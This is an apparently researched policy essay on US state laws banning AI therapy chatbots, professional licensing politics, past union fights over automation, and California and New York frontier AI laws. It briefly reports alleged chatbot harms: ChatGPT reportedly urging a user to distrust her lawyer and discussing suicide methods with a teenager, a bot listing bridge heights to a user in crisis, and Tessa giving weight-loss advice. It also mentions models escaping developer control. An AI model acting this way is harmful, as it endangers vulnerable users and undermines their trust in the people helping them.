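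Vermont went further. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines "mental health professional" to include psychotherapists without a licence, peer supporters and anyone else who provides mental health services professionally. The law therefore protects human providers as a group but gives licence holders no advantage over other humans. It lets companies offer AI therapy in approved research studies, and lets professionals prescribe or recommend software authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medicines and medical devices. The state's attorney general and private individuals can sue companies that break the law.

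### Who backed the bills and who objected

The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers campaigned for that state's law. In California, where outside groups formally sponsor bills, the state associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists sponsored SB 903, along with an association of agencies that employ therapists and the National Union of Healthcare Workers. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, quotes all four on the need for human judgement and accountability. None mentions its members' jobs, though the chief executive of the psychologists' association wanted AI to support licensed professionals "rather than replacing them".

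The bill's supporters included the state labour federation, the parent-teacher association, Mental Health America of California and a privacy group. This mixture of groups with and without money at stake fits the pattern Yandle described. Support from those without money at stake is better evidence that the bill had a public purpose, because a parents' association gains nothing from higher fees for therapists.

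Hospitals, the Chamber of Commerce, the technology trade group TechNet, two telehealth companies and the California Medical Association, a doctors' group, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The telehealth industry's lobby, ATA Action (2026), made the same demand in a June letter to the Assembly. TechNet objected that the bill would make clinicians a bottleneck for access to screening tools (So, 2026, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*). No developer of a general-purpose chatbot appeared under its own name on the list of opponents.

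The medical association's position shows that licensed professions don't always act together. Doctors often own or manage the practices that buy screening software, so a rule requiring a licensed person to approve each result would protect their role but also raise their costs. Therapists more often sell their own time and have less to gain from such software.

### A licensing board lobbies on a bill

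The California Board of Behavioral Sciences licenses marriage and family therapists, clinical social workers, professional counsellors and educational psychologists. By statute, seven of its 13 members come from outside these professions, so it is less open to suspicion than North Carolina's dental board was. Even so, it heard mostly from the professions when it took up AI. Helms describes a November 2025 online listening session whose panel came from two professional associations and an alliance of agencies for children and families. One of the associations later co-sponsored SB 903. The memo warned that too much regulation could hold back future technology, and suggested AI rules like the board's existing ones for advertising and telehealth.

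In April 2026 the board's policy committee recommended a position of "support if amended", and staff sent its comments to the bill's author and sponsors. The full board adopted the position on 8 May. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) for that meeting asked the author to

- add educational psychologists and social work interns to the list of professionals in the bill;
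- require a professional to review any AI analysis of a client's progress;
- require written consent, where the bill also allowed spoken consent, before AI could record a session;
- explain which board would deal with a chatbot that claimed no particular profession.

By August the author had agreed to the first two requests but not the others, according to a later analysis by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences. The board got its own licensees onto the list, which mattered to their livelihoods, but did not get the stronger consent rule for clients. However, it also asked the author to consider allowing apps that teach coping skills, as long as clients used them alongside treatment by a professional. A board that only wanted to suppress competition would be unlikely to suggest this, although the suggestion still left a licensed person in charge.

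The board had received only "a few" complaints about AI in therapy in the previous year. Its three examples all concern therapists' own conduct. One therapist used AI to write notes after the client had refused, another pasted a client's identifying details into an AI tool, and a third used AI to guide a session. These complaints support the parts of the bill on consent and privacy but not the ban on chatbots. The lack of complaints about chatbots doesn't show that they are harmless, though, because someone hurt by one would probably not think to complain to a board that licenses counsellors.

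Enforcement would have been weak. The board expected about 150 more complaints a year, a 5% increase, and asked for one half-time analyst to handle them. It can fine people up to $5,000 for unlicensed practice, a small sum for a large software company. It also couldn't tell whether it or the medical, psychology or nursing board would be responsible for a complaint about a chatbot.

### Newsom's veto

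California legislators narrowed SB 903 over successive versions. CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026) reproduces the official digest of each one. An early version barred anyone from offering therapy to the public, online or otherwise, unless a licensed person provided it. The final version barred companies from advertising or claiming to offer psychotherapy through companion chatbots, which are designed to maintain a human-like relationship with the user. The April version also counted "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" as psychotherapeutic communication, which would have included many ordinary expressions of kindness. The July version dropped this wording.

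The later versions of the bill allowed a machine to talk to clients without a professional's approval if the FDA had cleared it for that use and it complied with federal privacy law. This is important evidence against the view that the professions were simply protecting their income, since their associations kept sponsoring a bill under which software could qualify by passing an outside test. However, the associations gave up little at the time, because by late 2025 the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health treatment.

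California's SB 903 passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026), but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that Newsom objected in his veto message to the breadth of the restrictions, including the requirement that a professional approve routine screening results. The votes were large enough for an override, but California's legislature has not overridden a governor for more than 40 years.

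California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions had pressed for, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). The article also reports that union leaders warned that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed AB 1979, which prevents AI in health facilities from independently performing work that the law reserves for licensed clinicians. The two bills he vetoed would both have protected health care workers. One of them, AB 2575, would have protected clinicians from retaliation when they overrode an AI system, but Newsom thought the state's Labor Commissioner was not qualified to judge clinical standards.

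The result protects clinicians' legal role more than their freedom to exercise it. A hospital in California must leave the decision to a nurse or doctor, but a nurse who often overrules the software has no new protection from a manager who has paid for the software.

### Lawyers and ChatGPT

Lawyers have unusual control over their own licensing because in most states the supreme court, whose judges are lawyers, regulates who may practise law. However, an insurer brought a recent case over AI and unauthorised practice. In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois. A woman had settled a disability benefits claim with the insurer and later wanted to reopen it. According to the complaint, ChatGPT encouraged her to distrust her lawyer, whom she dismissed, and then helped her file dozens of motions. The insurer asked for about $300,000 for its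 legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages, arguing in part that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence. OpenAI said the case had no merit.

The insurer wanted to recover the cost of answering the woman who had used the chatbot, not to protect her or lawyers' income. Rules on unauthorised practice can therefore serve a third party. But some of the motions an insurer finds vexatious may have merit, and the person could never have afforded to file them without the chatbot. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their serious civil legal problems.

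The FTC dealt with a similar product without relying on a licensing rule. It accused DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. Unlike a ban on AI legal help, this approach punished a misleading promise but left other companies free to sell legal software that worked. A law against AI posing as a therapist has the same advantage over a ban on AI therapy. However, the FTC's approach would not stop a company from selling a useless product that it advertised modestly.

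### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor taking part in each decision. The trial runs under the state's scheme for temporary relief from its rules, which the Cato Institute praises. It covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions and excludes controlled substances such as opioids. Patients pay $4 per renewal, and a doctor reviews the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the software works alone.

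The American Medical Association warned that leaving doctors out of such decisions could endanger patients and doctors. In April members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the trial. Doctors know that a patient who asks for the same pills may need a blood test or a lower dose, which an outsider may miss. They also charge for appointments that a $4 renewal would replace, so their objection is consistent both with the view that licences protect patients and with the view that they protect doctors.

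The trial's safeguard is weaker than it looks. If reviewers found no serious error in 250 renewals, they could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 1.2%, which would allow up to about 12,000 serious errors in a million renewals. Doctronic has cited a study in which its treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but treating a new complaint is a different task from renewing an old prescription. It would be better to compare the trial with current practice, including the patients who run out of medicine because they can't get an appointment.

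### How dangerous and how useful therapy chatbots are

The best-known harms came from chatbots that companies did not sell as therapy. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in 2025, and his parents allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed clear signs of suicidal planning or intent in their conversations each week. The estimate does not measure how many of these people the service harms, and some may get help they would not have looked for elsewhere.

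General-purpose chatbots face lighter rules than therapy products. A 2025 California law, also by Senator Padilla, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, but it doesn't ban the products. The stricter rule applies to software that competes with licensed therapists, although the deaths that persuaded legislators mostly involved other software. The income-protecting view predicts this pattern. But legislators also could not realistically ban a product with hundreds of millions of users, so the pattern may be due as much to the power of the large AI companies as to that of the therapists.

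Some harms came from products made for mental health. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association announced it would close its telephone helpline, shortly after the staff voted to form a union. The association kept a chatbot called Tessa available, but took it down after users reported that it was giving them weight-loss advice. Both the workers and the people they served lost from the replacement.

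Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere tested several chatbots in 2025 with statements that a patient in crisis might make. Human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, and the chatbots did so much less often. In one prompt, a user who had just lost a job asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres, and a therapy bot gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers. Newer models may well do better, but legislators in 2025 and 2026 were reacting to results like these.

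The strongest evidence for the benefits is a trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers designed for treatment. They assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to use it for four weeks or to wait. Among its users, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% and anxiety by 31%, much more than among the people who waited. The researchers read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate answer. Senator Padilla's press release listed "Therabot" among the "AI Therapists" that companies were offering, though the Therabot in the trial was a university project.

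The trial doesn't show that an unsupervised chatbot is safe, or that it works as well as a person. Only 106 people used the chatbot, so even if none had been seriously harmed, the trial could have ruled out only rates of serious harm above about 3%. Waiting for treatment is also an easy comparison to beat, though a realistic one for many people. Padilla's office gave as a reason for the bill that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, and that this shortage was driving people towards chatbots. Nationally, only about half of adults with a mental illness received any treatment in 2024.

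Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot that does half as much good as a therapist. If 100 of them would otherwise have seen a therapist and the rest would have had no care, a ban gives the 100 the equivalent of 50 more full courses of therapy and takes away the equivalent of 450 from the other 900. If 700 would otherwise have seen a therapist, the gain is 350 and the loss is 150. On these assumptions, the ban helps only if more than half would otherwise have seen a therapist. A small number of deaths could outweigh these effects, and nobody knows the rate of serious harm or how many users could see a therapist.

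### Whether licensing raises quality

Research on human professions gives some idea of how limits on AI practice might affect quality and prices. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two of 12 studies and with higher prices in nine of 11. Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied an online marketplace for home repairs and found that customers cared about prices and reviews but hardly about licences. Stricter state rules reduced competition and raised prices without making customers more satisfied.

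Evidence from health care is more relevant because a bad psychiatrist is harder to spot than a bad plumber. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues found that state laws requiring midwives to have a licence, introduced in the early twentieth century, reduced maternal deaths by 6% to 7%. Licensing helped because the risk was large and training could reduce it. Many midwives had little training at the time, and infection was a common cause of death.

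Recent changes in what nurse practitioners may do are the nearest human parallel to AI in medicine. States differ on whether these nurses, who have advanced training, may prescribe drugs without a doctor. Diane Alexander and Molly Schnell found that letting them prescribe independently improved mental health and reduced deaths related to mental illness, particularly in places with few doctors. In emergency departments for veterans, however, David Chan and Yiqun Chen found that patients treated by nurse practitioners stayed longer and were more likely to return to hospital with preventable problems. Looser rules seem to help most where care is scarce and cases are fairly routine, and to do more harm where cases are urgent and complicated.

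On this evidence, a complete ban on AI therapy looks hard to justify as consumer protection for a mildly depressed adult with no therapist nearby. The case for restriction is much stronger for children and for people with psychosis or suicidal thoughts. The state laws mostly apply the same rule to everyone, as licensing does.

### Why these bills become law

Colorado enacted its ban on therapy chatbots on 3 June 2026, six days after Governor Polis's second veto of a bill requiring a human driver in self-driving trucks. Both bills required a human in a job that a machine might do, and organised workers wanted both. Therapists had the advantage of existing licensing law. A state that licenses therapists has already decided that untrained people shouldn't offer therapy, so legislators only have to agree that software counts as untrained. Truck drivers also need a licence, but most states' vehicle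 laws don't reserve the work for them.

The therapy bans also affect only a few small firms. Woebot, one of the oldest therapy chatbots, closed its app in June 2025. Companies that sell general-purpose chatbots can comply by not calling them therapy, so they have little reason to fight the bans. By contrast, a bill requiring a human driver in autonomous trucks threatens the whole business of companies such as Aurora, so a governor who signs one has more reason to worry about the industry moving to Texas.

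Finally, the harm is vivid, because parents whose children died after talking to chatbots have testified to legislators. No driverless truck company has yet faced a comparable case. People who would have benefited from a chatbot are much less visible, and many would not want to discuss their mental health at a hearing.

SB 903 affected hospitals, doctors and telehealth companies that wanted to use AI for screening, so it had opponents that therapy bans elsewhere mostly lacked. In his veto, Newsom objected to the part of the bill that raised their costs. One veto is weak evidence, and Colorado has enacted a law that also restricts how professionals use AI. Still, the veto suggests that therapists win easily when the losers are start-ups and patients, but less easily when the losers include other parts of the health care industry.

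### Tests that could decide it

Researchers could compare Illinois with neighbouring states before and after August 2025, when it banned AI therapy. If the ban protects patients, emergency visits for self-harm should fall relative to the other states, particularly among young people. If it mainly protects therapists, their fees and bookings should rise without any improvement in patients' health. The effects may be too small to detect, because people in Illinois can still confide in ChatGPT.

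A large trial would be more informative if it assigned people on waiting lists to an unsupervised chatbot, a chatbot that a therapist monitors, or the usual wait, and counted serious harms as well as symptoms. Ruling out a serious-harm rate above one in 1,000 users would take about 3,000 users without a single case. Utah could publish the software's error rate beside that of doctors who renewed the same prescriptions without knowing which answers came from a machine.

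SB 903 would have let FDA-cleared software talk to clients without a therapist's approval. If a company obtains such a clearance, the professional associations' response will help show what they want from the approval rule. Continued support for the clause would indicate that they want safe treatment regardless of who provides it, while new arguments for requiring a therapist in every conversation would indicate that the rule was protecting therapists.

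## How long past limits on automation lasted

Most of the rules on driverless trucks, AI actors and AI therapy are less than four years old, so nobody has yet seen how they fare as the machines improve. American railway crews, American dockworkers and English cloth finishers all organised against machines in earlier disputes that have since ended. Those disputes help to show whether organised groups facing losses stop a technology, delay it or accept it in return for compensation.

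### Firemen on diesel locomotives

Firemen fed the fire on steam locomotives, but the diesel locomotives that appeared on American railroads in the late 1920s had no fire to feed. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Akron & BBR Co* (1967), the firemen's union began signing agreements with individual railroads in 1933 to keep its members on diesels. In 1937 nearly all the railroads signed a national agreement that put a fireman on practically every diesel.

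The railroads gave up little in 1937, because most of their locomotives still ran on steam. By the late 1950s almost all were diesels, and trucks had taken much of the railroads' freight. In 1956 the railroads asked for the right to decide when to use firemen, then settled for a three-year truce. In 1959 they proposed to remove firemen from freight trains and from the yards where crews sort wagons. A presidential commission, federal mediators and an emergency board all failed to settle the dispute.

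In August 1963 Congress passed *Public Law 88-108* (1963) to prevent a national rail strike, sending the dispute to compulsory arbitration, which it had never before imposed in peacetime. That November the arbitrators ruled that almost all of the 33,000 firemen on freight and yard diesels were "not necessary", as Time magazine reported. The union could keep firemen on 10% of the crews. The arbitrators found that firemen kept a lookout and could take over from a sick engineer, and so rejected the common charge that they did nothing. But on freight trains the head brakeman usually rode in the cab and could do most of this too.

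By 1970 the award had eliminated 18,000 jobs, according to Emergency Board No. 177 (1970), a presidential panel. The railroads had saved more than $1 billion in six years, or about 80 cents a year for each American. The railroads did the campaigning because each shopper had so little at stake.

The award could bind the two sides for only two years, and the union had since demanded many of the jobs back, which the railroads said would cost $233 million a year. The panel refused to restore the jobs, but it thought that imposed settlements had failed, so it based its proposal on terms that the two sides had nearly agreed on. Under this proposal, railroads would hire no more firemen, and the 20,000 who remained would keep their jobs until they retired or moved on. Under a 1972 agreement, the railroads trained firemen for promotion to engineer.

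In 1985 another presidential panel recommended letting the last 5,000 or so jobs disappear in the same way, the Los Angeles Times reported in *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*. The two sides adopted the idea in that year's national contract, 48 years after the first national diesel agreement.

### State full-crew laws

The unions also got crew sizes written into state law. Arkansas required at least six people on most long freight trains from 1907, and added a law on switching crews in 1913. The laws exempted short railroads, including all 17 lines that ran only within the state, while 10 of the 11 interstate railroads had to comply with the first law. Legislators could please the unions at the expense of companies based mostly in other states.

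In 1958 Arkansas voters decisively rejected a proposal to repeal the state's laws on minimum train crews. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the railroads in 1966, when they argued that the 1963 federal arbitration law had overridden the state laws, and again in 1968, when they argued that the laws no longer made trains safer. The evidence on safety was mixed, since railway accidents had risen between 1964 and 1966 while crews were shrinking, and the justices left it to legislators to decide how much extra safety was worth.

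The railroads did better in other states. Californian voters approved smaller crews in 1964, and Washington voters repealed their state's law in 1966. New York repealed two of its three laws the same year but kept the one that required a fireman. In 1970 Emergency Board No. 177 wanted the union to promise not to oppose further repeals, in effect as one of the conditions for job protection. In 1981 Congress barred states from setting crew sizes for Conrail, a government-owned railroad it had formed from bankrupt lines in the north-east.

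### The federal two-person rule

The average train crew fell from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). Unions now want to stop it falling to one. Their argument gained force in July 2013, when an oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. The engineer had parked the train for the night and left before it rolled away, so it is hard to know whether a second person would have prevented the disaster.

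The Federal Railroad Administration proposed requiring two-person train crews in 2016. In 2019, during the first Trump administration, the agency withdrew the proposal because its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe, and tried to override state laws on crew size. A federal appeals court threw out that decision in 2021. The Biden administration revived the rule in 2022, and 98.5% of some 13,500 public comments supported it. It took effect in June 2024, after a campaign by unions and a 2023 derailment that spilled toxic chemicals in East Palestine, Ohio.

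The rule allows smaller crews under some conditions. Small railroads may use one-person crews on trains without hazardous cargo if they notify the agency and take some precautions. A large railroad must show that its plan for a smaller crew is "as safe or safer" than using two people. SMART-TD, the biggest union of train crews, went to court to defend the rule even though it allows smaller crews, which is weak evidence against the view that unions care only about who does the work.

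On 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the Federal Railroad Administration's two-person rail crew rule by two votes to one. The dissenting judge thought the agency had not properly explained its change of mind or considered the cost, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule*. The engineers' union, BLET, gave the Trump administration "full credit" for defending the rule. The National Taxpayers Union, which opposes the rule, says in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that the likely next steps are the full appeals court and then the Supreme Court.

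Officials under one president first abandoned the rule and later defended it, which gives the unions reason to want a statute. SMART-TD asks for one instead of "a reversible rule or regulation" in *New Railroad Safety Enhancement Act Builds Momentum*. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) reported that a House committee voted 54 to 11 in May 2026 to add a two-person requirement to the BUILD America 250 Act, after Trump endorsed it while seeking union support before the midterm elections. The same bill would let some trucks run with nobody aboard. Railroads objected that the safety measures would cost billions, according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams "hypocrisy" as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*.

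### Selling consent on the West Coast docks

Until the 1960s, dockworkers moved most general cargo by hand, in sacks, crates and rope slings. On the Pacific coast, the longshoremen's union had controlled hiring since a strike in 1934. Its contract limited the weight of each load and set the size of each gang. The contract covered every major port on the coast, so shipping companies couldn't avoid its limits by using another port. But by the late 1950s the union's leader, Harry Bridges, expected to lose a long fight against machinery.

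In October 1960 Bridges signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement with the employers. The employers could drop the load limits, use smaller gangs and bring in machines. In return they paid $29 million over five and a half years, about $1,900 for each of roughly 15,000 registered longshoremen. They also promised not to lay off fully registered men, and guaranteed them pay for 35 hours a week if machines reduced the work. A man with 25 years' service received $7,920 on retiring at 65, or could leave at 62 and draw the money at $220 a month.

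Cargo grew quickly, partly because of the Vietnam War, so the employers hardly had to use the wage guarantee. The economist Paul Hartman later estimated that they saved far more than they paid. The agreement did much less for casual workers and junior men, who had no guarantee.

The union also had to bargain over automation more than once. Containers, which the negotiators of the 1960 agreement had barely anticipated, helped cause a 134-day strike in 1971 and 1972. In 2008 the union accepted robotic equipment in exchange for other terms, and several terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have since automated. The current contract covers about 22,000 workers, more than in 1960, because trade has grown.

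### Delay on the East Coast docks

The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers at the Atlantic ports, also accepted smaller gangs in the 1960s in return for guaranteed pay, starting in New York with 1,600 paid hours a year. Some men drew the guarantee for decades while doing little work. The port of New York and New Jersey had more than 30,000 dockworkers in the mid-1950s and now has a few thousand.

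In 2024 the union wanted to keep out all automated equipment. On 1 October about 45,000 members stopped work at 36 ports from Maine to Texas, in the first coast-wide strike since 1977. Analysts at the bank JPMorgan estimated that the strike would cost the economy $3.8 billion to $4.5 billion a day, or about $84,000 to $100,000 per striker. After a short strike, ports can make up some of the lost work by working faster, but even a fraction of that sum is far more than a docker earns in a day.

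The strike lasted three days and won a 62% pay rise over six years, leaving automation for later talks. In December President-elect Trump publicly sided with the union. Members ratified the full contract in February 2025 with almost 99% in favour. The contract forbids equipment that works without any human involvement, and it lets employers add partly automated cranes only if they guarantee jobs alongside them.

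The limit expires with the contract in September 2030. Its cost is uncertain, because a 2024 GAO review found that ports with some automation reported mixed effects on performance. If automation eventually makes the Pacific terminals much cheaper, importers could send more goods for inland cities through them and on by rail. The Atlantic union controls dock labour on its own coast, so competition from the other coast is probably a bigger threat to the limit than the employers it bargains with.

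### Cloth finishers in Parliament

The English croppers were skilled men who finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and cutting it level with heavy hand shears. The gig mill, which raised the surface, and the shearing frame, which cut it, threatened their trade. A statute of 1551 already banned gig mills, and the croppers were organised well enough to win a strike at a leading Leeds manufacturer in 1802.

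From 1802 to 1806 the croppers and other woollen workers petitioned Parliament to enforce the old laws. The historian E. P. Thompson put the cost of their campaign at more than £10,000. Parliament instead suspended the laws in 1803 and renewed the suspension each year. In 1806 a parliamentary committee sided with the manufacturers, and in 1809 Parliament repealed the laws. Most croppers had no vote, and the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 had made their union illegal. They could stop work in one town, but manufacturers could have the cloth finished in another.

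Machine-breaking began among the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire in 1811, and the croppers of Yorkshire joined the next year. The government made destroying frames a capital crime, sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. Occasional attacks continued until 1816.

The violence didn't save the croppers' trade. In an 1817 petition, Yorkshire's croppers counted 72 gig mills, up from five in 1806. They reported that of 3,378 croppers, 1,170 had no work and 1,445 had only part-time work. The petitioners had reason to choose gloomy figures, but the hand trade did disappear within a generation.

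### Resistance as a brake on invention

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *The Lever of Riches* (1990) and later work, treats this kind of resistance as normal. In a free market a cheaper machine spreads even if the people it harms object, so they turn to laws, guild rules and violence. Mokyr uses this to explain why no country has led in technology for long. A burst of invention creates owners and workers with skills and equipment to protect, and over time they gain enough influence to slow the next burst.

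Competition between places weakens limits on automation. Many European towns restricted the ribbon loom, which wove several ribbons at once, in the seventeenth century. Basel let its merchants use the loom and became a centre of the ribbon trade. Guilds had no control over rival towns. Mokyr's account fits the croppers well, since British politicians worried about losing trade abroad and refused to enforce the old ban. The account is harder to test as a general law, because a country can lose its technological lead for many other reasons, such as war or the success of its imitators.

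### Losing income and losing power

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000) that groups block new technology when it threatens their political power as well as their income. A group that would lose income but keep its power does better to let the technology in and tax the gains, which it couldn't do if it lost its power too. A group that has no power to begin with can't block anything.

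In a 2006 model, a ruler decides whether to allow an innovation that raises output but also makes it easier for rivals to take over. Suppose the ruler collects 20 from the old economy and would collect 30 from the new one. If the innovation would lower a secure ruler's chance of keeping power from 98% to 90%, the ruler expects 27 with it and 19.6 without it, and so allows it. If it would lower a less secure ruler's chance from 80% to 50%, the ruler expects 15 with it and 16 without it, and so blocks it.

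Rulers who face fierce competition for power also tend to allow innovation, because people throw out rulers who keep their country poor. A ruler with a 30% chance of keeping power without the innovation and a 40% chance with it does better by allowing it. Rulers are therefore most likely to block change when their position is neither safe nor openly contested. A foreign threat can make them less likely to block it, since a backward country may lose a war. Acemoglu and Robinson contrast the landowners of Britain and Germany, who kept much of their power and tolerated industry, with the monarchies of Russia and Austria-Hungary, which held back factories and railways for fear of unrest.

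The model is about rulers, but the firemen's history suggests that its reasoning can also apply inside a labour movement. Until 1969 the firemen had their own union, which would have had little reason to exist without them. That year it merged with three others to form the United Transportation Union. Firemen made up less than a tenth of the new union's more than 262,000 members, and it could move them into other jobs it represented. Emergency Board No. 177 attributed the new plan, which combined the firemen's and brakemen's jobs, to the merger. The Pacific longshoremen likewise kept their control of hiring when they accepted the machines.

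The theory also helps explain why buyouts are not more common. If a machine saves its owner more than the workers lose, the owner could compensate them and still profit. But workers who give up control of the job lose the power to enforce later payments. The 1960 dock agreement reduced this problem because employers paid into a fund while the union still controlled the hiring hall. The croppers had no such power to trade, and nobody offered them compensation.

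### What made limits last and what ended them

| Case | What the workers could use | How long the limit lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firemen on diesels | Threat of a national rail strike | 1937 to 1963, with some jobs left in 1985 | Arbitration, then retirement and promotion |
| Arkansas full-crew laws | Sympathetic voters and legislators | 1907 until after 1968 | Repeal |
| Two-person train crews | Federal regulators | Since June 2024 | Still in force |
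| West Coast dock rules | Control of hiring at every Pacific port | 1930s to 1960 | Buyout |
| East Coast automation limits | Strike at 36 ports | Contract runs to September 2030 | Still in force |
| Croppers' ban on gig mills | An old statute, but few votes | Suspended 1803, repealed 1809 | Parliament |

Limits lasted where workers controlled something employers couldn't bypass, such as a whole coast's ports or a national rail network. Hollywood's writers and actors have had similar control over film production, but long-haul truckers, most of whom have no union, have not. Such control protects workers only until customers find an alternative. The railroads fought much harder over firemen's jobs once their customers began using trucks.

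Voters and regulators can keep a limit on automation in place for a time, even when the group that wants it doesn't control a bottleneck. Arkansas kept its full-crew laws for railroads for decades with popular support. Regulators are less reliable than voters, as the Federal Railroad Administration's changes of position on crew size show.

The gradual retirement of protected workers ended disputes that arbitration could not. The number of firemen fell from about 20,000 in 1970 to 5,000 in 1985, or roughly 9% a year, and the plan did not require any working fireman to lose a job. The people who lost out were younger people who would once have become firemen, who belonged to no union and probably never knew they had missed the chance.

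Peltzman's and Becker's theories predict that a limit should weaken as its cost grows. The firemen's rule mostly fits this prediction, because it cost little in 1937 and came under attack as diesels spread. But the theories don't easily explain why the rule survived for several years after its cost had become obvious, when the companies opposing it were well organised. Regulators approved the railroads' rates, so the companies could pass on some of the cost, which may have made them more patient.

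### How much three histories can prove

These histories are famous partly because the workers fought. Trades that gave up quietly or never organised left much less of a record, so the sample probably exaggerates how often workers fight. The successful groups also had several advantages at once. The Pacific longshoremen controlled a bottleneck, had legal protection for their union and benefited from growing trade, and we can't tell which of these mattered most. The croppers had none of the legal protections that American unions gained in the 1930s, so their defeat may reflect conditions in Britain in 1806 more than the effect of machines.

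Slow automation doesn't prove that resistance succeeded. The American telephone company AT&T began replacing its operators with mechanical switches in 1919 and didn't finish until 1978. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross attribute much of the delay to the difficulty of redesigning the rest of the business around the new equipment, not to resistance from the operators. Railroads would also have taken years to replace their steam engines, even without unions.

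One case outside the three supports the pattern. In 1974 New York's newspaper printers accepted computerised typesetting in return for lifetime jobs for about 1,800 men. They could stop the presses, but their newspapers faced competition from television and suburban papers. A better test would start from a full list of staffing rules instead of the well-known ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collected thousands of union contracts in the middle of the twentieth century. Researchers could identify every minimum-crew clause in those contracts, record whether the employer had competitors without such a clause, and measure how long each clause lasted.

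## Who gains and who loses from frontier AI laws

In most of the disputes so far, workers wanted a rule because it would protect their jobs or income. Laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, mainly aim to prevent disasters. Legislators worry that a model might help somebody make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or escape its developer's control. No occupation would gain much from preventing them. The companies that train the models would pay for the testing and delays, and nearly everybody else would benefit.

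Suppose a safety rule costs five developers $20 million a year each and cuts the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one in 1,000. On average the rule saves $1 billion a year, ten times its cost, but that is less than $8 for each American household. Nobody notices a disaster that didn't happen, and some of the people it would have hurt can't vote, donate or testify because they are not yet born. Developers can fairly reply that the numbers are guesses. If the rule cuts the chance by only one in 100,000, it saves a tenth of what it costs, and nobody can measure such small chances well enough to know which figure is right.

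Wilson would class frontier AI laws as entrepreneurial politics. If his scheme applies here, we should expect few of these laws to pass, and those that do to depend heavily on an alarming event or a skilled sponsor. We should also expect developers to get the strictest parts removed.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in California. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut a model down and a yearly outside audit. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

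OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, the most powerful Democrat in the state's congressional delegation. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, and so did Elon Musk, who owned an AI company. In August Wiener dropped a planned state regulator and a provision letting the attorney general sue over negligence before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had suggested several of the changes, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both chambers passed it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them.

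Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group's report recommended transparency, and Wiener built SB 53 around that recommendation. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

New York followed a similar course. In June 2025 the legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored in the Assembly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after the sponsors had agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

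| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Safety plan, shutdown ability, outside audits, no release of unreasonably risky models | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
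| Supporters | Safety groups, Hinton, Bengio, Musk | Safety groups, Anthropic | Safety groups, and OpenAI and Anthropic after the changes |
| Opponents | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Technology trade associations | Andreessen Horowitz, technology trade associations |
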